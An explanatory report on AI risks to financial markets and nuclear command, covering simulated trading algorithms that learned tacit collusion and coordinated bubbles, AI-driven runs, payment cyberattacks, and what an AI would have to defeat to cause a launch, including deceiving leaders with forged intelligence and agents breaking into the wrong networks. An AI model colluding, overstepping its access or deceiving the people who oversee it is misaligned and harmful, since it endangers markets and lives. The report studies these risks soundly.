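A five-second pause in trading on the Chicago futures exchange ended the plunge there and gave buyers time to return. Most share prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the plunge. In 2016, a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in an American court to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Experts dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

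Regulators then introduced limits on how far a single share can move before its trading pauses. Circuit breakers like these work well when prices fall because buyers need a moment to think, but they have failed in other conditions. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the limit stopped trading, and on 7 January the markets closed after less than half an hour of trading. China dropped the rule the same day.

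A pause in one market can also disrupt another. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes, early in the Asian trading day. The Chicago exchange paused trading in its sterling futures, but most currency trading takes place directly between banks and other firms, with no exchange to stop it. Some firms that had used the futures price as a guide offered fewer trades once it was gone. Adrian worries that AI will bring faster automated trading to such markets, where circuit breakers and "kill switches" (controls that shut down a trading program) may work less well.

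Cancelling trades doesn't always protect a firm from losses caused by its own software. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 affected stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days, while the wider market kept operating.

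### Algorithms that learn to coordinate

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. Newer ones can find strategies for themselves through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that pay. Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania explains the simple version that he studies, called Q-learning, in Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After trying an action, it updates the estimate:

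new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest result

Here, *w* is the weight on new experience, and the "latest result" includes the program's estimate of later profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case it is better.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several AI trading programs were given an asset's true value. The programs traded against traders who bought and sold at random and long-term investors who ignored news about the asset, while a market maker set the price. If every program traded heavily on this information, the price would quickly move towards the true value and their profits would shrink. By trading less heavily, they could earn more together, as members of a cartel do.

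The programs learned to trade less aggressively without communicating. When there was little random trading, they learned that if the price moved too far, the others would start trading aggressively and everyone's profits would fall, so none gained by trading more heavily. When there was a lot of random trading, a few unlucky losses made heavy trading look worse than it was, and the programs gave it up without ever correcting the mistake. The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the programs mostly competed.

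This behaviour makes prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others, but it isn't a crash. The team's follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), produced something closer to one. In it, the programs could plan ahead, and the market included investors who buy because a price is rising. The programs learned to buy together, create a bubble and then sell together to the investors who had followed the price up. This cooperation is hard to sustain because each program has a reason to sell before the others once the bubble is large, but the programs sustained it by learning to punish one another when prices strayed from the pattern.

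In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected that the first study did not show collusion, because collusion requires a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a good objection to the word "collusion", and perhaps to prosecuting anyone for it, but other investors would lose money whatever the behaviour is called. Goldstein answers that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms.

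A bigger weakness is that the simulation differs from a real market. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept. All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped them coordinate, although the researchers say this wasn't strictly necessary. Goldstein argues that the results are credible for real markets because awareness of being in an experiment can affect human volunteers but not programs. But real trading firms use different programs, change them often and limit their losses. Goldstein acknowledges that nobody outside the firms has data on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't easily look for the same behaviour in real prices.

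### Runs by software

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in May 2026, describes an experiment that tested whether AI investors would cause a run. Each AI investor held shares in a simulated fund and had to decide whether to cash them in. If the economy was weak enough, the fund would fail whatever the investors did. If the economy was strong enough, the fund could repay everyone at once. In between, it survived only if enough investors stayed.

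All of the Q-learning investors cashed in their shares, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive a full run. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well as hot ones. Suppose leaving always pays 6, while staying pays 10 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of 9. A program that values staying at 10 and gives new results a weight of one half would lower its estimate to 5 after a single failure. It would then leave most of the time and so have little chance to correct the mistake.

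The same kind of learning error made all the programs in the fund poorer, but it made those in Dou and colleagues' market richer as a group because it kept them from competing.

AI investors that used large language models never rushed to pull their money out when the economy was strong. When it was neither strong nor weak, their behavior became unpredictable. The models were identical and had the same instructions, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their beliefs became more alike and they tended to act together.

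These results suggest that replacing one kind of AI with another could change how likely a run is, even if the economy stays the same. They are weaker evidence about how likely a run is in a real fund. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but machine learning includes many methods besides Q-learning. A real manager might also notice that a program was selling for no reason and overrule it. The researchers suggest circuit breakers as one safeguard. For a fund, the closest equivalent is a limit on withdrawals, which can stop a run but may frighten investors in other funds that could impose similar limits.

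A sudden fall in prices is more dangerous when investors who react alike have also borrowed heavily. In September 2022, many British pension funds were using similar strategies that involved borrowed money. When government bond prices fell, the funds had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash, which pushed prices down further and led to new demands. The Bank of England broke the cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. AI played no part in the episode, but AI systems that shared a strategy might cause a similar cycle if their owners had also borrowed heavily. A five-second pause in trading would not have helped the pension funds, because they would still have owed the money when trading resumed.

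### An attack on payments or clearing

The third way to disrupt the financial system is to attack the computers that move money and keep records. A bank that can't send payments may still receive them, so money flows in and stays there. Other banks that were counting on that money run short and delay their own payments.

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, modelled the effects of an attack that stops a bank from sending payments, using data from Fedwire, the system through which American banks make large payments. They estimated that if any one of the five most active banks could not send payments for a day, the disruption would significantly affect 38% of the network on average. If other banks became nervous and held on to their money, the missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic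 output. They also found that an attack on a shared technology supplier could affect banks that otherwise had little to do with each other.

Their estimates describe what could happen before the authorities step in. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York able to receive and pay for government bonds, but unable to deliver them to buyers and collect the money. The New York Fed lent it $22.6 billion overnight, and the bank repaid the loan after fixing the fault. Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft later studied a real cyberattack that disabled a technology supplier to American banks for several days. The banks that used the supplier sent fewer payments, and the banks waiting for that money ran short. But the Federal Reserve kept its payment system, Fedwire, open longer, and banks that needed cash used their reserves or borrowed, so the disruption did not spread much further.

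In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the American arm of the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted its trading in US government bonds. It temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY, the company that settles many such trades. Staff reportedly sent trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The parent bank supplied the money, and the bond market kept working.

In all three cases, people still knew who owed what. Central bank lending can replace money that arrives late, but it can't determine which of two conflicting ledgers is correct. If attackers secretly changed account balances for weeks, a bank might have to stop payments while it worked out when the errors began. The same problem at a clearing house could leave hundreds of firms unsure of their debts at once. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that some clearing houses are too central to be allowed to fail.

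A backup site that copies every change immediately would copy the false records too. Many American banks therefore store daily copies of customer accounts in a separate "vault" that their normal systems can't alter, under an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Even a sound backup helps little if staff don't realise they need it. Faulty hardware stopped the ECB's main payment system for most of a working day on 27 February 2025, but staff first suspected the database and lost hours before they switched sites.

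In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with researchers at Cambridge University to estimate the cost of a very severe hypothetical attack on a major payment system that disrupted businesses around the world. The estimated loss was $3.5 trillion over five years, an average across three versions of the scenario that ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. That is 35 times the $100 billion at which the experts in the Delphi study counted a financial loss as catastrophic, but less than 1% of what the world would normally produce in five years. The estimate assumes the attack succeeds and doesn't measure how likely that is. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject because its members sell cyber insurance.

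### How regulators responded in 2026

On 15 May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the British authorities told financial firms that the most advanced AI models were a "step-change in capability". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026), they expected firms to be able to detect, contain and respond to faster and more disruptive attacks. In July, the Bank of England also warned that as AI finds more flaws, banks will have to repair their systems more often and more quickly, and that a botched repair can cause an outage even without an attack.

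The banking industry was calmer. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, summarised the July message as a change in the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk rather than a new risk. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 group of large economies. He made a similar point in an August letter to G20 finance officials, warning that the newest models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

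Cheaper attacks matter because the financial system includes many small firms. Adrian thinks the most sophisticated banks may be able to defend themselves fairly well because they have access to the best models and specialists. But attackers often look for the weakest firms, and the New York Fed's economists found that trouble at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the payment network.

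The Bank of England plans to include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms cope with cyberattacks and lost services. It is also preparing an exercise in which the authorities must respond to several incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). At Sintra, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the bank, wondered whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This would be difficult if both relied on the same cloud company. Recent outages at Microsoft and Google had already led the Bank of England to warn firms against depending on a single provider of critical software.

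### Which shocks could last

Cecchetti and colleagues take the broadest view of how AI could endanger the financial system. They match 11 existing features of AI, such as speed and the widespread use of similar models, with five sources of systemic risk, including heavy borrowing and services that nobody else can provide. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. They don't say how strong each effect is, so their list doesn't show which danger is greatest. But they note that flash crashes have so far done limited harm, and they think existing regulatory tools, if refined, are broadly adequate to manage the risks from AI.

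Past events support fears of sudden price falls. False news and automated selling have moved markets many times, and prices have usually recovered the same day. AI may make such episodes more frequent and could spread them to markets without circuit breakers. But a price fall would probably cause lasting damage only if it forced heavily indebted investors to sell, as one did in Britain in 2022, or started a run on a bank that was already weak.

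The record is less reassuring about attacks on payments and clearing, because the most capable AI models are only months old. Attackers have stolen money and disabled systems, but no known attack has corrupted the records of a major bank or clearing house badly enough to stop a country's payments for weeks. The nearest comparison for a long shutdown is the physical attacks of 11 September 2001, after which American share markets stayed closed for four trading days and damaged communications kept some banks from making payments. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September, and the markets reopened the following Monday with the records of who owned what largely intact. An attack that destroyed or falsified both those records and their protected copies could do damage that neither a trading halt nor a central bank loan would repair.

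## Could an AI launch nuclear weapons by itself?

Missile crews accept orders from only one source, unlike banks, which have to accept instructions from millions of customers and so can't cut themselves off from outside networks. Governments have spent decades trying to make sure that a launch order from any other source won't work. An AI that tried to fire the missiles by itself, like the computers in *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, would have to defeat those precautions. The public knows more about the American precautions than about any other country's.

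### How the United States orders a launch

American planners want nuclear weapons that always work when the president gives the order and never work otherwise. Hays (2026) calls this the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The two aims conflict because every backup route that helps real orders get through is another route that must be guarded against false ones.

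A launch in response to an attack would begin with a warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, confirm the detection. Officers then assess the evidence in a series of scripted conference calls that bring in the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule him. A military aide stays near him with the "football", a case that reportedly contains war plans. The president chooses a plan and proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate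 that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. He could also order a nuclear strike when no attack is under way, since the United States has never promised not to strike first.

The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turn the decision into a short coded message. They send it by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft with trailing antennas that can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they hold. Two people must confirm the order and act together, and on land-based missiles a second crew in another control centre must normally act too. Most American nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code.

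| Stage | Person | Code | Physically separate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers who assess the data | None | Satellites and radars |
| Conference | Commanders and officials | None | Secure lines |
| Decision | The president | None | None |
| Authentication | Staff who check the president's identity | The president's codes | The card he carries |
| Transmission | Command centre staff | The coded message | Military communication links |
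| Crew action | At least two people | Sealed codes | Launch controls |
| Arming | The crew | Unlocking code, for most weapons | The lock on the weapon |

The United States introduced several of these barriers to restrain its own people. Hays recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers sometimes felt they were losing control of the nuclear forces. Air Force leaders had authorised nuclear-armed bomber flights near Soviet borders without the president's explicit approval. Such worries sped up the introduction of the locks.

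Locks work only if people use them properly, though. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force kept the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that it wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### What an AI would have to do

An AI agent that broke into a computer in this system and tried to fire a missile would need to forge a valid order. As far as the public knows, the codes for this are on cards and in sealed packets, not in a database it could search. It would also have to send the order over military links and get at least two people to act on it. If it somehow controlled the launch equipment directly, it could still face the lock on the weapon. According to public accounts, American locks shut down after a few wrong attempts, which should prevent an AI from finding the code by trying one character after another,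 as the computer in *WarGames* does. Nobody has published a complete account of how a hacked computer could lead to a nuclear explosion.

Better hacking ability would help with only some of these steps. OpenAI's models succeeded against the unmonitored network in the Zero Energy test, which suggests that an AI could get into a defence supplier's office network. But hacking would not help with a step that requires an officer to turn a key by hand.

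The AI would also need a reason to act, though it could be less extreme than the goal of extinction in RAND's study. An agent testing military networks could break into the wrong machine, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But to cause a launch by accident, it would have to get past a series of barriers designed to stop deliberate attackers.

People could interrupt the attempt at several points, but some would be more likely to succeed than others. Staff at the command centre would know that no conference had taken place and that the president had given no order, but a missile crew might not. Crews train to obey a valid order quickly, without hearing the reasons for it, so they would probably reject a badly forged order but obey a perfect forgery.

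No one is publicly known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority, by computer or otherwise. Known faults have tended to make the weapons harder to use. In October 2010, for example, an equipment failure in Wyoming cut normal communication between launch crews and 50 missiles for about an hour. An intruder would probably also find it easier to block an order than to forge one. Blocking orders could still be dangerous, because a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might think an attack had begun.

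### What separation from the internet protects against

Keeping a network physically separate from the internet stops a distant intruder from connecting to it. It also makes attacks harder to control, because a malicious program that gets in can't easily send information out or receive new instructions. This is a particular obstacle for AI because today's most capable models need powerful computers, so a program hidden in a small component would have to work without such a model.

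Malicious software can still enter a network with no internet connection through suppliers' equipment, technicians' maintenance devices or software updates, and insiders already have access. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably arrived on a portable drive or a contractor's computer. In 2008, a flash drive carried a spying program into the American military's classified networks. Neither program was AI, but an AI could help attackers write similar programs and break into suppliers, whose office networks are usually online. The two cases show only that malicious software can get into disconnected networks, since neither involved launch controls.

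Old equipment has also provided some protection. Until 2019, the Air Force sent some nuclear messages through a system that used eight-inch floppy disks. Hays explains that many core systems are analogue or otherwise outdated, which reduces their exposure to some modern attacks. The risk rises where new digital parts join old ones, because attackers can try to insert malicious software, send false signals or block real ones there. The supply chains for the new parts also need protection.

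The United States is replacing much of this equipment. New communications satellites are due by the 2030s and will be able to incorporate AI later. For missile warning, the armed forces are moving from a few large satellites to many smaller ones, and future systems may mix military and commercial equipment. Existing nuclear systems have to be strictly certified to work exactly as intended and introduce no errors. Hays warns that the new networks are arriving faster than people are working out how to certify them.

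Modernisation can also improve security, since new systems can have better encryption and replace old parts that would eventually fail. But a judgement about today's equipment may not hold in ten years. The published plans mostly cover sensors, software and communications rather than the president's codes or the crews' part in a launch. If the human steps stay the same, modernisation is more likely to give an intruder new ways to falsify information than a way to fire a missile.

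### What is known about other countries

The American precautions are a poor guide to the other eight nuclear-armed states. In Britain, the prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. By public accounts, a British crew can fire without a code from London, so Britain relies heavily on the crew. In France, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

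Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each reportedly have a communications briefcase, but outsiders disagree about whether the president can order a launch alone. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so software alone could not have launched them, though Western analysts believe it now keeps some warheads mounted on missiles. India and Pakistan have each described a command body that includes political leaders. Israel doesn't confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

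North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command. There is no public evidence that a machine would launch the strike, and "automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders. For most nuclear-armed countries, outsiders don't know which networks carry launch orders, what locks the weapons have or how much of the process is already automated.

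### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The best evidence that a government might automate part of a launch is Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union first tested it in 1984, when its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could respond. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces.

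By Thompson's account, Perimeter did nothing until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the communication links to the general staff still worked. If the links worked and no further signs of attack followed for a while, it shut itself down, on the assumption that commanders were alive to decide. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. According to the passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, that person might be a minister or "a 25-year-old junior officer fresh out of military academy".

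The officers in the bunker could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew over the country, they would send launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, and the rest of the process needed very little human help.

David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, called the bunker officers "the so-called human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The officers would have been cut off from everyone else, with sensors indicating that their country was under nuclear attack. Experts disagree about how much protection they gave. Some think the officers, trained to obey, would have launched the rockets without hesitation, while others think they would have paused to think.

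Other descriptions leave out these officers. RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", and lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main scenarios for an unintended nuclear war. RAND's description is compatible with Hoffman's account if the officers count as operators rather than national leaders. The accounts based on interviews with former Soviet insiders are probably closer to how the system worked in the 1980s, because they are more detailed and include people at both the start and the end of the process.

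Perimeter may work differently now. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. In 2018, a former commander, Viktor Yesin, said that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* points out that he didn't explain how. The change could be as small as new radios or as large as the removal of the officers.

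Perimeter followed a few fixed rules and needed no AI. It shows that a government may let a machine take over part of the chain of command, but not that a machine could seize that role for itself. Soviet leaders gave Perimeter its access, and it could act only after someone had switched it on. An AI given a similar role would not need to steal codes or break into a network, because its owners would already have given it access.

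### The argument for an American version

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists proposed going further than the Soviet Union had. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president with six minutes or less to respond. If an enemy believed it could destroy the American leadership before anyone gave an order, the threat of retaliation might no longer deter it.

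Lowther and McGiffin considered four ways to deal with the shrinking time available to decide on a response. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when it saw an enemy preparing, or place its own weapons close to its rivals to try to force them to negotiate, but each of these had serious drawbacks. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces. Perimeter, by contrast, passed the final decision to an officer. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous", and said that their main concern was the lack of time rather than this remedy.

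The reaction was mostly critical, as Lowther (2019) acknowledged two months later in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He explained that they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, even the head of the Pentagon's AI centre was sceptical. Chris McGuire recalled on ChinaTalk that when he suggested, two years later, that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would want to do such a thing.

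O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim that the president was running out of time to respond to an attack. He argued that Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach a headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could be hard to detect, but that danger has existed for decades. Some American submarines would be at sea and able to retaliate whatever Russia built.

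O'Brien also doubted that an AI would have reliable information about what was happening. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer's success at the board game Go, but a Go program always has complete information about the board. Before a nuclear war, an enemy would try to feed American sensors false information, and once fighting began, it would try to destroy them. A system that launched when its data became patchy could start a war by mistake. A system made to tolerate such gaps would have the same trouble as the people it was meant to replace. O'Brien preferred cheaper measures such as mobile command posts, British-style letters for submarine captains, or in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft.

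Lowther and McGiffin revised the proposal about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would only speed up the analysis and remind the president of the chosen response. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy. It would then match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree, and people would step in if the results differed.

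Manual mode could help a president who has never practised for a nuclear attack, and it leaves the decision with a person. Automatic mode is much harder to defend. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has chosen the responses in advance. But the system would still decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it matched, and a mistake about either could start a war. Using several algorithms gives good protection only if they make different mistakes, but these would all use the same sensors, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test them on.

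In an article in the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando concludes that letting AI make launch decisions would create a catastrophic risk without improving security. One reason is that AI copes badly with new situations. The case for automation is stronger if only deterrence matters. Orlando acknowledges that the main advantage of a dead hand, or automatic retaliation system, is certainty, because a retaliatory strike would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. An enemy might also hesitate if it merely suspected that retaliation was automatic.

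War on the Rocks has published the objection that a state could use automated nuclear forces to back an attempt to change the status quo, as well as to deter an attack. For example, it could seize territory and announce that its missiles would launch automatically if anyone intervened. That threat might be more believable than one a leader could withdraw, which would give a government a reason to build such a system even if its missiles were already safe from a first strike.

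### Deceiving the people who hold the authority

An AI that could not forge an order might still persuade someone to give a real one. In the American system, the checks after the president's decision are meant to establish whether the order is genuine, not whether his reasons are true. If he gave the order because he believed a lie, his codes would work, the message would be valid and the crews would have every reason to obey. Advisers could object, but the Congressional Research Service reports that doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and changes than to a refusal.

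An AI couldn't order a launch by imitating the president's voice on the telephone, because it wouldn't have his codes. Persuading a single missile officer wouldn't be enough either, since that officer couldn't act alone. The president and the people and systems that inform him are more useful targets. To be convincing, false signs of a missile attack would have to appear on both the satellites and the radars, but they would have to last only until he decided whether to launch.

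A slower deception could bypass the warning sensors. Hays's imagined crisis between NATO and Russia begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to manipulate public opinion and corrupt the data used to train AI systems. An AI, or people using one, could add forged messages and false intelligence about the other side's plans until a leader believed war was unavoidable. The slower pace would give experts more time to find the forgeries, but it could also let the false story spread through reports that seemed to confirm one another.

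False information has already affected how leaders use force and talk about nuclear weapons. In August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on American ships that almost certainly never happened. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister read a fake news story in which Israel threatened to destroy his country with nuclear weapons, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the dispute went no further. Neither case involved AI or came close to a nuclear launch. But they make deceiving leaders a more plausible route than seizing the weapons directly, because an AI would have to deceive only the few people who already have the authority to order a launch.

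## False alarms and shortened decision time in nuclear warning

False information can also reach leaders when nobody is trying to deceive them. AI could make this more likely, but the danger predates it. Several times during the Cold War, American and Soviet warning computers falsely reported attacks, and each time someone doubted the warning.

### The alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland warned NORAD of a massive Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The radar's signals were reflecting off the rising moon. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear, but its designers hadn't thought of the moon.

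Wright notes that some accounts of what happened next describe a calm check of the equipment and others near panic. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling by Today I Found Out, gives the credit to Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander. He asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon doubted that the Soviet Union would attack a country its leader was visiting.

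The alarm of 9 November 1979 is better documented. *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by the White House military aide William Odom, includes the memo in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained it to President Carter. Brown wrote that a simulated attack meant for testing had got into NORAD's live display, which showed more than 200 missiles on their way from Soviet submarines. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that this was false. But officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute they noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. Ten fighters took off during the alert, and so did the president's airborne command post, without Carter on board.

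The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the November 1979 false alarm to test software that had somehow moved into NORAD's live display. It calls the common explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Another false alarm followed seven months after the first, and the Pentagon blamed it on a 46-cent chip. Messages that should have reported zero missiles contained stray 2s, so command posts saw warnings of 2 incoming missiles, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors had again detected nothing.

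The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like missile launches. Petrov had learned in training to expect a massive first strike, and later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service only the year before, and ground radar had found nothing to support their warning.

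Petrov's main argument would not have worked in 1979, when the screens showed an attack of about the size he would have expected. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles. The 1979 alarm was dismissed for a more reliable reason, because other sensors contradicted it.

Brown told Carter that the episode was largely reassuring, because the system allowed human judgement to override computer mistakes. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led nervous officers to launch bombers or worse. Forden adds that each repair solved only the last problem. The Pentagon built a separate training facility after 1979, but the faulty chip still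 caused a false alarm. The Thule radar and the Soviet satellites were both new when they failed, so a new AI warning system might also have its worst failures early.

### How much one alarm proves

A calculation with invented figures shows why political tension matters so much. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, so it can be far below 99.9%.

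Now suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Ten million days would include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch nearly all of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that day might be 1 in 100. Ten million days like that would include 100,000 attacks. The detector would catch 99,900 of them and give 9,900 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms would be real. The detector is exactly as good as before. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the general formula is:

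chance of attack after an alarm = 0.999*p* ÷ (0.999*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

A second detector can change the answer completely. The table is based on the assumption that the second detector is as reliable as the first and that the two make mistakes independently.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | If the second detector also gives an alarm | If the second detector stays silent |
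|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 1 in 100 |

If one detector raises an alarm and an equally good one detects nothing, the second result exactly cancels the evidence from the first. This is roughly what happened in 1979, when satellites and radars showed no attack. But if both detectors run the same faulty software, a second alarm may add no evidence.

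No instrument measures the starting chance of an attack, so officials have to estimate it, as Slemon in effect did when he asked where Khrushchev was. In a crisis, they might put it at 1 in 100 when it is far lower, and then mistake an ordinary false alarm for a near-certain attack. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides will be moving forces, testing equipment and perhaps jamming each other's sensors.

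### No real attacks to learn from

A learning system finds patterns in examples. Engineers have plenty of examples of missile launches from tests and conventional wars. Forden notes that American satellites detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the Gulf War. A program can therefore learn to recognise a launch. But no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so examples of an attack have to come from simulations. A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, so a team that forgot about the moon when designing a radar would probably have left the moon out of the training data too.

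This also undermines any confidence figure the system displays. We can check a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days she gave that forecast, but nobody can do the same for a warning system's estimates of nuclear attack.

The figure also depends on the mix of training examples. Suppose engineers train a program with the same error rates as the detector above, and half of their simulated days include an attack. The program will learn that an alarm means an attack 99.9% of the time, which is true in the simulation. On a real day with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack, the same alarm means an attack only 1% of the time. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common the event really is, but for nuclear attacks they can only guess how common it is. A president who saw "99.9%" on a screen would need to know that the figure applied to the simulation.

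### How readily people follow a machine

Petrov doubted his computer, but another officer might not have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Researchers have measured it in a military task, though one much easier than judging a missile warning.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more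 than ignorance or real knowledge does. But these figures include people who switched to a correct answer, so they measure reliance on AI more than error.

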